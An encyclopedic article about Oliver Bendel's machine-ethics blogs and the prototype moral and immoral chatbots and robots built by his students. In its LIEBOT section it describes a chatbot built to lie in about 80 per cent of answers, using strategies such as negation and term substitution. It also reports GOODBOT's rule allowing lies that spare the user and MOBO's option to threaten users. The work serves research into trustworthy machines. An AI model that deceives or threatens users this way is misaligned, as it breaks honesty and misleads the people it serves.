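# Oliver Bendel's blogs maschinenethik.net and informationsethik.net

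## Who runs the blogs and what a typical post contains

Oliver Bendel is a philosopher of technology and a professor at the School of Business of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW). He runs three websites on the ethics of machines and digital media: maschinenethik.net ("machine ethics"), informationsethik.net ("information ethics") and the English-language blog robophilosophy.com. He posts about his talks, publications and projects, such as chatbots with built-in moral rules and robots that spare animals. He occasionally comments on other work in AI and robotics.

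Bendel was born in Ulm in 1968, studied philosophy, German philology and information science at the University of Konstanz, and took a doctorate in information systems at the University of St. Gallen, according to the English blog's *Contact* page. His dissertation dealt with anthropomorphic software agents (programs with a human-like look or manner) and early social robots, according to the biography on the *Scientist* page. In 2010 he took over a module at FHNW on computing, ethics and society, which later became "Informationsethik" (*AI Ethics at the FHNW*). He still teaches there, at the Institute for Information Systems. In *450 Keywords Digitalisierung* (2022), Bendel dates informationsethik.net to 2012 and maschinenethik.net to 2013; robophilosophy.com followed in August 2019.

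### Two disciplines

Information ethics examines the moral questions that information technology and digital media raise, such as who may see a person's data. Machine ethics studies and builds machines that follow moral rules. In the preface to his dictionary *300 Keywords Informationsethik*, dated October 2015, Bendel (2016) calls information ethics essentially a discipline of reflection and machine ethics a discipline of design. He writes that information ethics requires only thinking and some practical sense, while machine ethics sooner or later requires hands-on building.

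An information ethicist studying a chatbot asks whether the company behind it should keep the transcripts, while a machine ethicist writes a rule for what the chatbot does when a user mentions suicide, builds that rule into the chatbot, and tests it.

Bendel still worked this way more than ten years later. *Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar* (2026), a post about his stay there from September 2026 to August 2027, describes his method in unusual detail. In information ethics, he first establishes what a system does, which data it processes and what effects it has, and only then turns to privacy or responsibility. He does not derive his moral judgment from this description alone. In machine ethics, he builds prototypes to find out whether and how a given moral rule can be implemented in software. He then examines the result for contradictions and unexpected consequences,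 and reconsiders the ethics in light of them.

The place of machine ethics within ethics is disputed. In the 2015 preface, Bendel considers whether it is part of information ethics or the counterpart of human ethics, the ethics of what people do. He leans towards the second view, but the dictionary covers both machine ethics and information ethics because separating them would have been artificial.

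The philosopher Janina Loh objects to this ranking. Philosophers commonly divide applied ethics into domain ethics (*Bereichsethiken*), such as medical ethics or business ethics, each concerned with one area of life. Bendel places machine ethics on a level with human ethics rather than among these domains. He also accepts the traditional view that ethics usually concerns human morality, and Loh points to the tension between the two positions. Loh considers robot ethics both a special field of machine ethics and a domain ethics within it.

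If ethics only "usually" concerns human morality, there is room for a second kind, provided machines can perform moral acts in their own right. Bendel thinks they can, in a restricted sense. In the 2022 dictionary he describes machines as possible moral agents of a very special kind, and calls such agents moral machines. He doubts that they can be moral patients, beings to whom others owe consideration, because even highly developed systems do not feel or suffer. *Robophilosophy*, the English blog's introduction, treats it as undisputed that people can implant morally justified rules in robots that are not conscious of what they are doing or why. On that account the machine's morality comes from the people who put it there, which gives Loh's objection much of its force.

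### The form of a post

A post on robophilosophy.com is nearly always a single paragraph, typically 150 to 300 words long. The opening sentences give a date and a place. Bendel then names the people involved, with their titles and affiliations, taking care to include the students who did the programming. If there is a paper, he quotes much of its abstract. The last sentence often points to a website or a download.

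Bendel runs the site himself, but the posts refer to him in the third person, as "Prof. Dr. Oliver Bendel" or "the philosopher of technology". The site is non-commercial. Guest authors are welcome if they write scientifically and don't promote a company, but they are not paid.

*The Red Attraction Effect*, from August 2026, is a typical post. It covers a paper that Katharina Kühne of the University of Potsdam wrote with Bendel and three others and presented at the Robophilosophy conference in Dublin. The study tested whether the colour red makes humanlike robots more attractive, as earlier research had found for people. Forty-four heterosexual women rated sixteen images of robots, and the researchers found no such effect. The post reproduces the abstract, including this negative result. Because the blogs habitually reproduce abstracts, their posts seldom contain criticism of a paper that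 isn't already in the paper itself.

Proofreading is light. The post on the opening of the 2026 conference in Dublin has the title *Robophilosophy 2016 Opens at UCD*.

The blogs also return to the same subjects. A paper on whether AI models can tell genuine laughter from fake got one post in May 2026, when the conference accepted it, and another in July, when Sahan Hatemo, an FHNW student, presented it in London. Both posts give the same findings in much the same words. Conferences get separate posts for the call for papers, the extended deadline, the opening and the farewell.

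### One project in four posts

WhereIsIt, an assistant that helps blind people find things at home, went through the whole cycle in 2026. A user might tell the assistant that the medication is on the kitchen table. When the user later asks where it is, the assistant reads out the last known place. The launch post, *WhereIsIt*, argues that existing aids such as Microsoft's "Find My Things" often depend on a camera that recognises objects, which uses a lot of energy, makes mistakes and is not always acceptable on privacy grounds. Damian Huckele took on the work as a bachelor's thesis under Bendel, and the kick-off meeting was set for 17 March.

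The mid-term post, *Towards Accessible Everyday Assistance* (2026), covers a presentation on 19 May. By then Huckele had reviewed the literature, defined the requirements and sketched a first design. An expert interview with Steve Weidel, a blind developer and founder of the firm INKLUTEC, had also confirmed that the project met a practical need and brought out several requirements, including simple voice control, portability and optional Bluetooth tags that make a sound when someone is looking for the tagged object. The planned program consisted of speech recognition, language processing, a local record of objects and their locations, and a synthetic voice for the answer.

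Huckele gave his final presentation on 3 August. According to *WhereIsIt Project Comes to an End*, the finished prototype worked entirely offline and without a camera, and the user pressed a button to talk. About half of the post covers Bendel's earlier work for blind people, including a 2024 paper on the app Be My Eyes and a 2025 project that turned wildlife webcams into spoken descriptions. The post calls the application intuitive but contains no test results. Neither this post nor the next mentions the Bluetooth tags described earlier.

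*Not Searching, But Finding* (2026) introduces an article of the same name by Bendel and Huckele, which Wiley Industry News published on 6 November. The post itself reports that twelve participants in initial tests completed 84.4 per cent of the tasks, with some assistance. It also notes that speech recognition, accessibility and reliability need improvement, and that real-world tests with blind users have yet to take place.

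*WhereIsIt* (Huckele, 2026), the summary on FHNW's site for student projects, gives more detail than the blog post. The test had sixteen scenarios. If all twelve participants attempted every one, 84.4 per cent corresponds to 162 of 192 attempts. Basic recording and retrieval went particularly well, but more complex operations and fully non-visual use were less reliable. The last of these is the most awkward finding for a tool meant for blind people, and the blog post covers it only with the word "accessibility". The 84.4 per cent is decent evidence that the software works but weak evidence that a blind person could depend on it.

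### How many posts, and of what kind

Bendel's English blog has recently gained about ten posts a month. It had nine in May 2025, at least ten in May 2026 and eight in August 2026. July 2026 was busier, with about seventeen, but five of the first seven posts that month came from one four-day conference in London. The running list of posts gives a similar rate. On 24 October 2026, the list showed ten posts to a page, and its eighth page began with *SAGA*, a notice from early spring about a symposium on sexuality and generative AI. About seventy posts had therefore appeared since that notice, or about ten a month.

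Most of the posts concern Bendel or his circle. Of the eight posts from August 2026, seven are about his own work, his students' work or a conference at which he appeared. The eighth is a report on the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It describes the robots' fluid kickboxing as impressive, although people steer them remotely, and says they still have trouble coming to a controlled stop after a sprint.

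Ten posts in the blog's "AI ethics" category run from *Chatbots for Endangered Languages* (April 2026) to *IEEE Honors Pioneering Work in AI Ethics* (late 2026). Ten posts in its "machine ethics" category run from *The CARE-MOMO Project* (about October 2022) to *A Look Back at GOODBOT* (2025). The posts divide by main purpose as follows.

| Type of post | "AI ethics" (about April to late 2026) | "Machine ethics" (about October 2022 to 2025) |
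|---|---|---|
| Project news | 1 | 2 |
| Publications | 2 | 2 |
| Events | 2 | 3 |
| Commentary | 0 | 1 |
| Retrospectives | 5 | 2 |

Some of these posts could be classified differently. The only commentary, *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines* (2025), is mostly a history of a chatbot that Bendel designed to lie, with a judgement of ChatGPT and similar systems only at the end. If it were counted as a retrospective, none of the twenty posts would be commentary. The IEEE post includes news of a digital badge from the engineers' association, but it counts as a retrospective here because it is mainly about Bendel's contributions to a set of ethical guidelines years earlier. Two of the other retrospectives under "AI ethics" are nearly identical texts about EU law, one from before a deadline and one from after it.

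Even so, half of the "AI ethics" posts are retrospective, a high share for a blog about a fast-changing field. It is harder to tell whether Bendel has become more retrospective, because the two sets of posts differ in subject as well as period.

The category pages also don't give the site's total output, because the labelling is inconsistent. Two posts from May 2025 are missing from the "machine ethics" list, though both belong there by any reasonable standard. One is about how language models answer the trolley problem (whether to let one person die to save five), and the other is about a chatbot that Bendel's student steered with rules of politeness. The "AI ethics" list includes the May and November posts on WhereIsIt but not the one from August. The numbers in the blog's web addresses don't give a total either, because static pages share the numbering with posts.

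### The evidence for the German-named sites

The evidence for maschinenethik.net and informationsethik.net is thinner and second-hand. Part of it comes from posts that an FHNW blog copied in 2016 and marked "Quelle: maschinenethik.net" ("Source: maschinenethik.net"). FHNW's *The GOODBOT Project* (2016) presents an article by Bendel about a chatbot that responds to users in distress, with a quotation from the article, its publication date and a link. FHNW's *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengröße* (2016; roughly, "Human lives are not a quantity to be reckoned with") presents an interview in the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* in the same way and also gives the page number. Both look much like the later English posts. But FHNW chose what to copy, so these two posts cannot show how often maschinenethik.net published or how much of its content was commentary.

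In the 2015 preface to his dictionary, Bendel names both blogs among the sources from which he took and reworked material, which suggests that they held reference material as well as news. Baumann (2014) describes a separate address, informationsethik.info, as a platform Bendel founded for the FHNW School of Business with money from the Ernst Göhner Foundation. It offered a list of links, a list of experts, a bibliography, a dictionary of 180 terms and 40 discussion papers for teaching. Baumann does not connect this platform with informationsethik.net, so the two may have had different contents. There is also no evidence that any post on robophilosophy.com is a translation of a German one.

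## 2012 to 2018: the German platforms and the first moral chatbots

Bendel began his *Kleines Lexikon der Informationsethik* ("Small Dictionary of Information Ethics") in 2012, and he dates informationsethik.net to the same year. By June 2014 the dictionary had about 180 entries. According to FHNW's *Das KLEINE LEXIKON DER INFORMATIONSETHIK auf ictk.ch* (2014), the trade website ICTkommunikation had just started to republish them, beginning with "Quantified Self", the practice of measuring one's own body and habits with digital devices. The dictionary was also on informationsethik.info, the platform that FHNW's *«Moral auf Knopfdruck gibt es nicht»* (2014) announced on 6 May 2014.

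The .net address is older than the .info one. Two of Bendel's magazine articles from 2013, *Good bot, bad bot* and *Über gute und böse Maschinen* ("On good and evil machines"), already list informationsethik.net in their author notes. Neither note mentions maschinenethik.net, which Bendel dates to 2013. The site may have started after the articles went to press, or he may have left it out. He was running both sites by October 2015, when he wrote the preface to his dictionary.

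In a 2014 interview with Baumann, who worked in communications at Bendel's own school, Bendel said informationsethik.info was meant to introduce private individuals, pupils, students, lecturers and company employees to information ethics and the basics of media literacy. He hoped that IT companies in particular would use its texts to make their staff more aware of moral problems, and Baumann did not press him on whether companies would read them. Bendel admitted that as an ethicist he often saw the risks first, so he wanted the platform eventually to have a place for "cyberhedonism" too, his word for enjoying the internet and its gadgets. He did not expect the site to make anyone a better person, but he thought that better-informed consumers and businesspeople could be held more responsible for what they did.

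He stated these aims for the .info platform only. The .net sites also stored files. maschinenethik.net held PDF copies of newspaper articles that quoted Bendel, and the proceedings of a 2016 conference in Cracow where he presented a paper. He also published "design studies" there, captioned pictures of machines that nobody had built yet.

### What the reposts contain

Sarah Straumann reposted ten texts from the two .net sites on the blog of FHNW's Institute for Information Systems between 17 February and 17 March 2016. She credited eight to maschinenethik.net and two to informationsethik.net. Eight of the ten report that a newspaper or magazine had quoted Bendel. Of the other two, one announces a book of his essays and the other describes a talk he gave at the Swiss stock exchange.

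Nearly all the events in these posts took place between early February and mid-March, so maschinenethik.net must have published at least eight posts in about six weeks. The two sites also covered some of the same subjects. Straumann credited a post about *Der Spiegel*'s cover story on self-driving cars to informationsethik.net, and posts about newspaper articles on such cars to maschinenethik.net.

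In May 2016 FHNW reposted another text from maschinenethik.net, one day after the online magazine Telepolis published Bendel's article on his chatbot GOODBOT. Both the article and the post are in English, so maschinenethik.net carried at least some English text three years before robophilosophy.com began.

Half of Straumann's ten posts are about self-driving cars. The latest, *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* (2016), relays Bendel's interview with the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*. Bendel told the paper that he found it hardly acceptable for machines to decide over human lives, though he was not against self-driving cars as such. He worked on collisions with animals instead, and wondered whether a car could brake for the last frog of its species if nobody was driving behind the car.

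In *Der Sonntag* a day later, he explained why a self-driving car raises a moral question that a human driver may never face. In an accident, a human driver has time only to follow reflexes, while a car can evaluate many observations in an instant and then drive on, swerve or brake. Bendel wanted "hybrid" cars in which people could still intervene, and thought Google's plan to remove the steering wheel and pedals was a mistake. He would have allowed self-driving cars on straight roads between cities but banned them in city traffic for the time being.

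He had been more relaxed in 2013. *Über gute und böse Maschinen* describes a formula that one of his students devised for a self-driving car to minimize damage and danger to life in an accident. Bendel's only reservation there is that the people affected might not always agree with the result.

Bendel's later position has a gap, because a steering wheel doesn't help a human driver make moral choices if an emergency leaves no time for them. Keeping the wheel does prevent people from programming the choice in advance, which seems to be what Bendel objected to.

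### GOODBOT

Work on the first moral chatbot began with a test of existing chatbots. According to Bendel's chapter *Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik* (2018), he and his collaborators told several widely used chatbots in 2012 that they wanted to kill themselves or were planning a rampage. Some chatbots replied that the topic didn't interest them, and others steered back to the subject they were programmed for. *Über gute und böse Maschinen* probably describes the same test, which one of Bendel's students carried out for a term paper. In this account, most of the chatbots reacted with anger and incomprehension or answered in riddles. Only one answered the question about suicide with a hotline number, which was no use in the country of the student's fictional user.

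Bendel then drew up seven "meta-rules" for a better chatbot and published them in summer 2013, before the programming began:

1. GOODBOT makes it clear to the user that it is a machine.
2. It takes the user's problems seriously and helps where it can.
3. It does not hurt the user through its looks, facial expressions, gestures or words.
4. It does not lie, or else makes it clear that it is lying.
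5. It does not moralise, and it indulges in cyberhedonism.
6. It is not a snitch and does not evaluate its conversations with the user.
7. After some time, it nudges the user back to reality.

In *Good bot, bad bot*, Bendel called the list a first draft and explained his reasons for the rules. The first and seventh are meant to keep users from getting lost in an illusory world. The third resembles Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Bendel also saw that the rules could conflict. If a user is talking about a serious problem when it is time to encourage them to go offline, the second rule should override the seventh.

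Three students, Christian Horn, Mario Moser and Justin Toubia, built the prototype and had to change two of the rules. In the revised rules, as given in Bendel's Telepolis article, GOODBOT could lie if the truth would hurt the user, which put the third rule above the fourth. It could also evaluate conversations, but only to improve its own statements and questions. The second change was unavoidable because a chatbot cannot detect a user's distress without evaluating what they type.

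GOODBOT first asked for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence, and about their situation and interests. Age and employment could already mark a user as at risk. It then checked every input against a knowledge base of alarming words and sentences that the students had written, such as "suicide", "rampage" and "I have lost my job". Each match added points to a running total, though most inputs earned none. As the total rose, GOODBOT moved through three levels. On the first two it asked questions and tried to console the user. On the third it gave an emergency number and asked the user to call it.

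The messages and point values in this example are invented. Suppose the three levels begin at 2, 4 and 8 points. A nineteen-year-old writes that he has lost his job, which adds 2 points, and GOODBOT asks what happened. He changes the subject to football, which adds none. Then he asks whether he is totally worthless, which adds another 2, so GOODBOT consoles him and asks whether he has someone to talk to. When he writes that he wants to kill himself, another 5 points bring his total to 9, and GOODBOT gives him the emergency number.

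The method depends on the designers anticipating the right phrases. A user who hints at suicide in words missing from the knowledge base gets no points, while someone describing the plot of a violent film may get several.

The emergency number was also where the prototype fell furthest short of the idea. Bendel wanted GOODBOT to work out the user's country from the IP address and so avoid the useless hotline from the 2012 test. The Telepolis article presents this as an advantage over other chatbots. But GOODBOT ran on a single computer without an internet connection. Bendel acknowledges in a footnote to the 2018 chapter that the function was hardly used, and writes there that GOODBOT could scarcely have been deployed in practice.

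FHNW's May 2016 repost includes the Telepolis article's statement that GOODBOT responds "more or less appropriately" to morally charged statements, but omits the admission, a few sentences later, that the developers had only roughly outlined some functions. Bendel wrote in 2013 that the prototype must be tested systematically. The Telepolis article reports no such test and still calls for extensive testing.

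The repost is, however, more exact about dates than some later accounts. It dates the project to 2013/14 and the presentation of the prototype to early 2014, and the students' report is also from 2014. In a 2018 article for the trade magazine *Netzwoche*, Bendel writes that "we" created GOODBOT in 2013, and the summary of his handbook chapter *Das GOODBOT-Projekt* (2018) also refers to the "project of 2013". That year is correct for the rules and the start of the work, but not for the finished prototype.

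### LIEBOT

Before GOODBOT was finished, Bendel was already thinking about its opposite. *Good bot, bad bot* ends with the question of whether a good chatbot might need a bad one beside it, as in a police interrogation. On 11 September 2013 he published an article on the "Lügenbot", or LIEBOT, and other "Munchausen machines", his term for machines that systematically produce falsehoods, after Baron Munchausen, the teller of tall tales. One of his examples is an automated weather report that gives the temperature in Basel as 20 degrees instead of 19 to attract tourists.

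LIEBOT was meant to lie systematically, reversing GOODBOT's fourth rule. Bendel anticipated the objection that lying requires consciousness or intention. He grants that machines have no consciousness but thinks they may have something like an aim. Anyone who dislikes the word "lie" can say instead that the machine produces untruths.

Kevin Schwegler, then a student at FHNW, built the chatbot LIEBOT in 2016. When a user asked a question, LIEBOT searched the internet for an answer that was probably true and then altered it using one of seven strategies. The source had to be right, because a strategy such as negation could turn a false statement into a true one.

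The simplest strategy was negation, which would turn a statement that Basel lies on the Rhine into a statement that it doesn't. More elaborate strategies replaced a term in the true statement, sometimes in several steps, using outside services such as WordNet, Princeton University's database of English words grouped by meaning, and Yahoo's list of what "people also search for". *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, a much later post on the English blog, gives an example from summer 2016, when LIEBOT used information from Yahoo to produce the claim that Donald Trump was President of the United States, which was false until the following January. Replacing one politician with another whom people often look up would give such a result.

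Some of the seven strategies had variants. In his 2018 chapter, Bendel deliberately omits most of the technical detail but notes that some strategies were risky and others certain to work. Schwegler set LIEBOT to lie in about 80 per cent of cases. Its on-screen avatar revealed some of the lies by growing a long nose with one strategy and blushing with another.

LIEBOT had a small stock of prepared lies and half-truths on two subjects, energy drinks and Basel as a tourist destination. According to Bendel's *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* (2020), the strategies could turn these into new lies, and when no strategy applied, LIEBOT gave the user the original lie.

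Outside these two subjects, even the developers could not predict what LIEBOT would answer, although it did not learn from its conversations. When the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* asked who Angela Merkel was, it replied that she was Chancellor and "the best rapper in the world". Bendel could not explain the answer offhand. He was proud of such results, and writes that no human being lied the way LIEBOT did. A Swiss Sunday paper called it a better liar than people are. The Merkel answer supports only Bendel's claim, because the lie is unusual but not believable.

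The project was partly defensive. Bendel and Schwegler hoped to learn how to build trustworthy machines by building one that lied, and they compiled advice for programmers and users. Bendel, Schwegler and Richards presented the plan in Cracow that November in *The Liebot Project* (2016). Bendel and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin discussed on a panel there whether people may build deceptive machines. Both thought they may, but for very different reasons, since Arkin did research for the military.

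The public never had access to LIEBOT, but about fifty people who asked by email got to try it. Then some of the connected services disappeared, and there was no budget for repairs.

### LADYBIRD

Bendel's machines for animals started from his article on the relationship between animal ethics and machine ethics, which *AI & Society* published in December 2013. FHNW's *Zur Verbindung von Tier- und Maschinenethik* (2013) called it one of the first to connect the two. A year later, he published a design study for LADYBIRD on maschinenethik.net. LADYBIRD is a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds and other harmless insects.

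To turn the picture into rules, he used an annotated decision tree, a branching diagram of the machine's choices with the reasons written in. Bendel's *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016) demonstrates the method with a self-driving car that is considerate of people and animals. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, applies it to the vacuum cleaner. The tree starts with the robot vacuuming and then branches:

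1. Is there something in the robot's path? If not, it carries on.
2. If there is, is it an animal? If not, the tree continues with other considerations.
3. If it is an animal, how big is it? A cat is too large for the robot to suck up, so it is not a problem. A ladybird is small enough, so the robot has to stop.

Each branching point can have several numbered annotations. One at the third step might be that people should not kill harmless animals needlessly. Others might concern operating safety or cost. Bendel thinks the moral machine results, in a sense, from making these considerations explicit.

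However, the annotations do not change what the robot does, which depends only on the branches. Developers can use the annotations to justify their decisions, and the manufacturer can print them in the manual so that buyers know what they're getting.

To recognise a ladybird, the robot checks for a red or yellowish colour, then for the pattern of dots, and finally uses image recognition on the whole object. Bendel justifies the last step by noting that a piece of pizza can also be red with dots.

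He concedes that the moral assumptions in the tree are crude, and that some people buy a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders. A manufacturer could make an exception for spiders, he writes, although this would contradict the animal-friendly approach. But he uses the point against critics who say moral machines are bound to fail because they would need an ethics the whole world agrees on. In a household, he argues, the owner's morality is enough. Customers who care about insects can buy the robot that spares them, just as others buy fair-trade coffee.

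That works as long as nobody outside the household has a stake in the outcome. It also fits his position on cars. Sorting animals by size, appearance and species seems to him much less problematic than sorting people.

Alen Brisevac, Simone Calcagno and Barbara Stierli built the LADYBIRD prototype in 2017. They adapted the decision tree and wrote the rules in Java. According to Bendel's *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019), the result was a small mobile robot that interrupted its work when it detected ladybirds "or similar objects". This wording leaves open how well the robot could tell ladybirds from other objects. Bendel's 2018 chapter dates LADYBIRD to 2016, which must be a mistake, because he only advertised the project to students in January 2017.

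### BESTBOT

BESTBOT was to combine GOODBOT's concern for the user with LIEBOT's connections to the internet. Bendel again began with a captioned picture on maschinenethik.net. In slides from November 2017, he planned for the chatbot to detect problems from the user's face and typing as well as the text. If someone wrote that everything was fine but looked miserable, BESTBOT would ideally detect the contradiction and estimate how likely it was that something was wrong.

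The BESTBOT project began in March 2018. The summary in *The Bestbot project* (Bendel, Studer and Richards, 2019) lists text analysis, facial recognition and emotion recognition among the prototype's methods, but not typing analysis. It calls BESTBOT a moral machine "with some immoral implications", especially for privacy and people's control over their own data.

GOODBOT's sixth rule originally forbade the chatbot to evaluate even the text of a conversation, whereas BESTBOT also analysed the user's face. Bendel admitted in his 2018 chapter that the protection BESTBOT offered might have serious drawbacks for users, above all if an outsider gained access to the system. He wrote that BESTBOT should therefore be made as secure as possible, but that security was not the project's main goal. He was more interested in a debate about the chatbot's "dark side", part of which he assigned to information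 ethics.

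## 2019 to 2022: an English blog and machines with adjustable morals

Bendel founded robophilosophy.com in August 2019 to draw more attention to robot philosophy as a field of research, according to the author note for his talk *The Morality Menu Project* (2020).

Some of the early posts are about other people's work. One reproduces the abstract of a paper by Torty Sivill of the University of Bristol on statistical models of moral judgement. Two others present chapters from the *Handbuch Maschinenethik* ("Handbook of Machine Ethics"), which Bendel edited, so these posts also advertised his book. In the chapter featured in *Learning How to Behave*, Bertram Malle of Brown University and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University argue that nobody can program the vast network of human norms in advance, and that robots will have to learn them.

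The blog also carried some opinion. *The Future of Autonomous Driving* argues that self-driving cars belong on highways, not in cities. Bendel had said much the same to a Swiss newspaper in 2016.

Social robots, which are built to interact with humans or animals, got more space than before. One post is about a robot from Cornell University that resembles a bin bag and uses a camera under its nylon skin to tell a prod from a hug. In another, two of Bendel's students look for new uses for Hugvie, a soft Japanese figure with a smartphone pocket in its head.

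Bendel also followed three conference series: the Spring Symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), usually held at Stanford; the biennial Robophilosophy conference; and the International Conference on Social Robotics (ICSR). Some posts are simple notices, such as a reminder of the paper deadline for ICSR 2023. More often, a post quotes the organisers on the conference's theme and then turns to Bendel's own contribution. *Towards a Proxy Machine* does this for Robophilosophy 2020, which had moved online because of the pandemic, but it gives the wrong year for the conference.

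The reports written after the conferences are friendly. One describes Robophilosophy 2020 as "a complete success". According to *The CARE-MOMO in Florence*, the room at ICSR 2022 in Florence was crowded and the chair remarked several times how interesting Bendel's approach was. Neither report mentions a question or an objection from the audience.

### The morality menu

Bendel's LADYBIRD project left open what to do about customers who want their vacuum cleaner to remove spiders. In a note to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt*, he considers a "kill button" for particular animals, or a menu that lets users adapt the machine's morality. The menu idea became the morality menu (MOME), an on-screen list of rules, each with a slider to switch it on or off.

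Bendel sketched a menu for voice assistants in April 2018. *The Birth of the Morality Menu* mentions two design studies, one for LADYBIRD and one for a voicebot like Google Duplex, which makes reservations for its owner by phone. He described both in an article for Telepolis on 27 January 2019. An English version followed a week later, and the blog's *Abstracts* page lists it as a translation.

*Development of a Morality Menu* announced that FHNW would develop a menu for a robot in 2019. Instead, three students, Ozan Firat, Levin Padayatty and Yusuf Or, built one for a chatbot called MOBO between June 2019 and January 2020. The user first enters personal information and then sets nine rules of conduct. The settings determine whether MOBO pays compliments, shows prejudice or threatens the person it is talking to. It uses the person's name and addresses them formally or informally.

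The following example, with invented replies, shows how the rule on compliments works. Anna Keller has chosen informal address and switched compliments on. She writes that she has passed an exam, and MOBO answers, "Congratulations, Anna, you must be very clever." She then switches compliments off and writes the same sentence again. MOBO answers, "Good, Anna, then the exam is behind you." The setting changes only the kind of reply that is permitted, while her message and the information MOBO has about her stay the same.

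Nine switches with two positions each allow 512 combinations, which is a lot for a student project but very few for representing a person's morality. In the abstract of his 2020 talk, Bendel nevertheless claims that a machine with such a menu acts as its owner would, "in detail". The abstract of the published version, *The morality menu project* (Bendel, 2020), omits this claim and refers only to users' moral preferences. This is more accurate, although only some of the settings, such as those for threats and prejudice, concern morality, and those for compliments and forms of address are closer to manners.

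Simon Giller, another FHNW student, tried to turn the menu into a standard. His bachelor's thesis of 2020, the subject of *The MOML Project*, proposes a "morality markup language". A markup language labels the parts of a text so that a computer can process them, as HTML does for web pages. Giller wrote a formal template for files of moral rules, so that anyone can write one and automatically check whether it has the right form. He saw people's differing moral ideas as the biggest obstacle to a standard, so he used the menu to let each user define the rules, which the language only has to transmit. He left a shared vocabulary to future work, and without one, two manufacturers could write valid files but mean different things by "polite".

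### From chatbot to care robot

The robot version followed in 2022, when Marc Heimann, supervised by Bendel, developed CARE-MOMO, a "morality module" with a menu, for Lio, a care robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. Lio could already move, sense its surroundings and talk, but its users could not adapt it to their moral and social ideas. Heimann sorted the module's sliders into three categories. According to *The CARE-MOMO Project*, care recipients use the sliders to decide how they want Lio to treat them.

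Heimann and Bendel planned to present the result at the company's headquarters near Zurich at the end of October, and took it to the Florence conference in December. CARE-MOMO was a prototype to help the company decide what to put into its product, and the abstract of their paper leaves tests in care facilities to F&P Robotics. Even so, *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* states that the menu supports patients' autonomy and "ensures" their well-being, and the blog's post from Florence calls the menu "proven", though the project posts report no test with patients that would support either word.

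Other researchers were working on the same problem. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, also rejects fixed moral standards for care robots. *Machine ethics in care* starts from the premise that robots working without constant supervision by human carers need some capacity for moral decisions. It examines whether such a robot should be a "moral avatar" of the person it looks after, which is close to what Bendel calls a proxy machine. A much later post, *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel*, defines a proxy machine as one that carries out moral rules set by people but has no consciousness or responsibility itself.

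### Should users set a machine's morals?

According to three of the posts on the menu, Bendel discusses its advantages and disadvantages, but neither those posts nor the abstract of the 2020 paper mentions a specific disadvantage. The paper concludes that a menu "could be a valuable extension for certain moral machines", so he evidently doesn't want one in every machine.

One advantage of the menu is that it gives the people who live with a machine some control over its morality, which manufacturers or developers usually fix in advance. For care recipients, Bendel also appeals to autonomy. The menu fits the view he took with LADYBIRD, that the owner's morality is enough in a household.

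How much freedom users should have depends largely on who bears the consequences. With CARE-MOMO, patients set the sliders that determine how Lio treats them, so the case for free choice is strong. It is weaker if the patient is confused, or if a setting makes work harder for the nurses. The vacuum cleaner's owner, by contrast, makes a choice whose consequences fall on the spider.

The voicebot is the hardest of Bendel's cases because it talks to strangers. The reading list for Telepolis' *Das Moralmenü* includes a *Washington Post* report from June 2018 on why Google Duplex had started introducing itself as a robot. If a menu had a slider for that introduction, the owner could turn it off, and a restaurant employee would no longer know that a machine was calling. The owner's autonomy is a poor argument for allowing this, since the employee also has a moral claim but can't control the slider.

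MOBO's option to threaten people raises the same difficulty. The option makes sense in a laboratory, where Bendel wants to study immoral machines as well as moral ones, but in a product somebody would have to decide whether to offer that slider. Users can choose only among the options the manufacturer provides, so the manufacturer keeps much of the moral responsibility.

### Counting the machines

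Bendel occasionally reviews his own work on the blog. *Artifacts of Machine Ethics*, about a talk in Potsdam in June 2019, presents GOODBOT, LIEBOT, LADYBIRD and BESTBOT, and announces another project for the end of the year. This was E-MOMA, a machine meant to improve its own morality. *Happy Hedgehog* then introduces a robot lawnmower that stops for hedgehogs as "the sixth artifact", although the project was due to run until January 2020. The numbering seems to include E-MOMA before it was finished.

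By early 2020 the figures were higher. *Moral and Immoral Machines* reports that Bendel had invented 13 artefacts since 2012 and that he and his teams had built nine of them. MOBO would account for one of the three added to the earlier six. The text doesn't identify the other two. It names only LADYBIRD and LIEBOT and leaves the full list to an illustration.

*25 Artifacts and Concepts of ME and SR*, from about the end of 2023, gives a total 12 higher than the first post did four years earlier. But the first total covers machine ethics only, while the second adds social robotics ("SR"), so the increase doesn't mean that Bendel invented 12 moral machines in that time. The later post also mentions two chatbots for Latin and for Vallader, a Romansh idiom, which are meant to help people learn and preserve a language, not to follow moral rules. Both totals include ideas that nobody had built,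 but only the first post gives a separate number for finished machines. The second also describes an app for interpreting animals' body language that a team had yet to develop, and doesn't make clear whether the app is one of the 25.

The same post ends by claiming that in machine ethics, Bendel and his changing teams are "probably among the most active groups worldwide". It cites the total of 25, presentations at conferences, articles in journals and the media, a book by Misselhorn that discusses two of the animal-friendly machines, and coverage on Indian, Chinese and American platforms. Most of this shows that the work received attention. The total is evidence of activity, but it includes work outside machine ethics, and the post doesn't compare it with any other group's total.

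Elsewhere, the blog mentions researchers who could serve as a comparison. One post mentions Susan Leigh and Michael Anderson, who programmed a Nao as a care robot, and *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* calls Luís Moniz Pereira one of the "most active machine ethicists in the world". Bendel's claim is plausible if activity means the number of small prototypes, since new students arrive every year and each team can build one. His post gives no reason to believe the claim by other measures, such as tested systems or influence on other researchers.

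### HUGGIE

*Moral and Immoral Machines* also announced that HUGGIE, a social robot, would "see the light of day" in 2020 if the project was accepted. HUGGIE was to hug people, "especially customers", and so contribute to a good life and to economic success. Bendel took the idea from HuggieBot, a hugging robot that Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker had tested at ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

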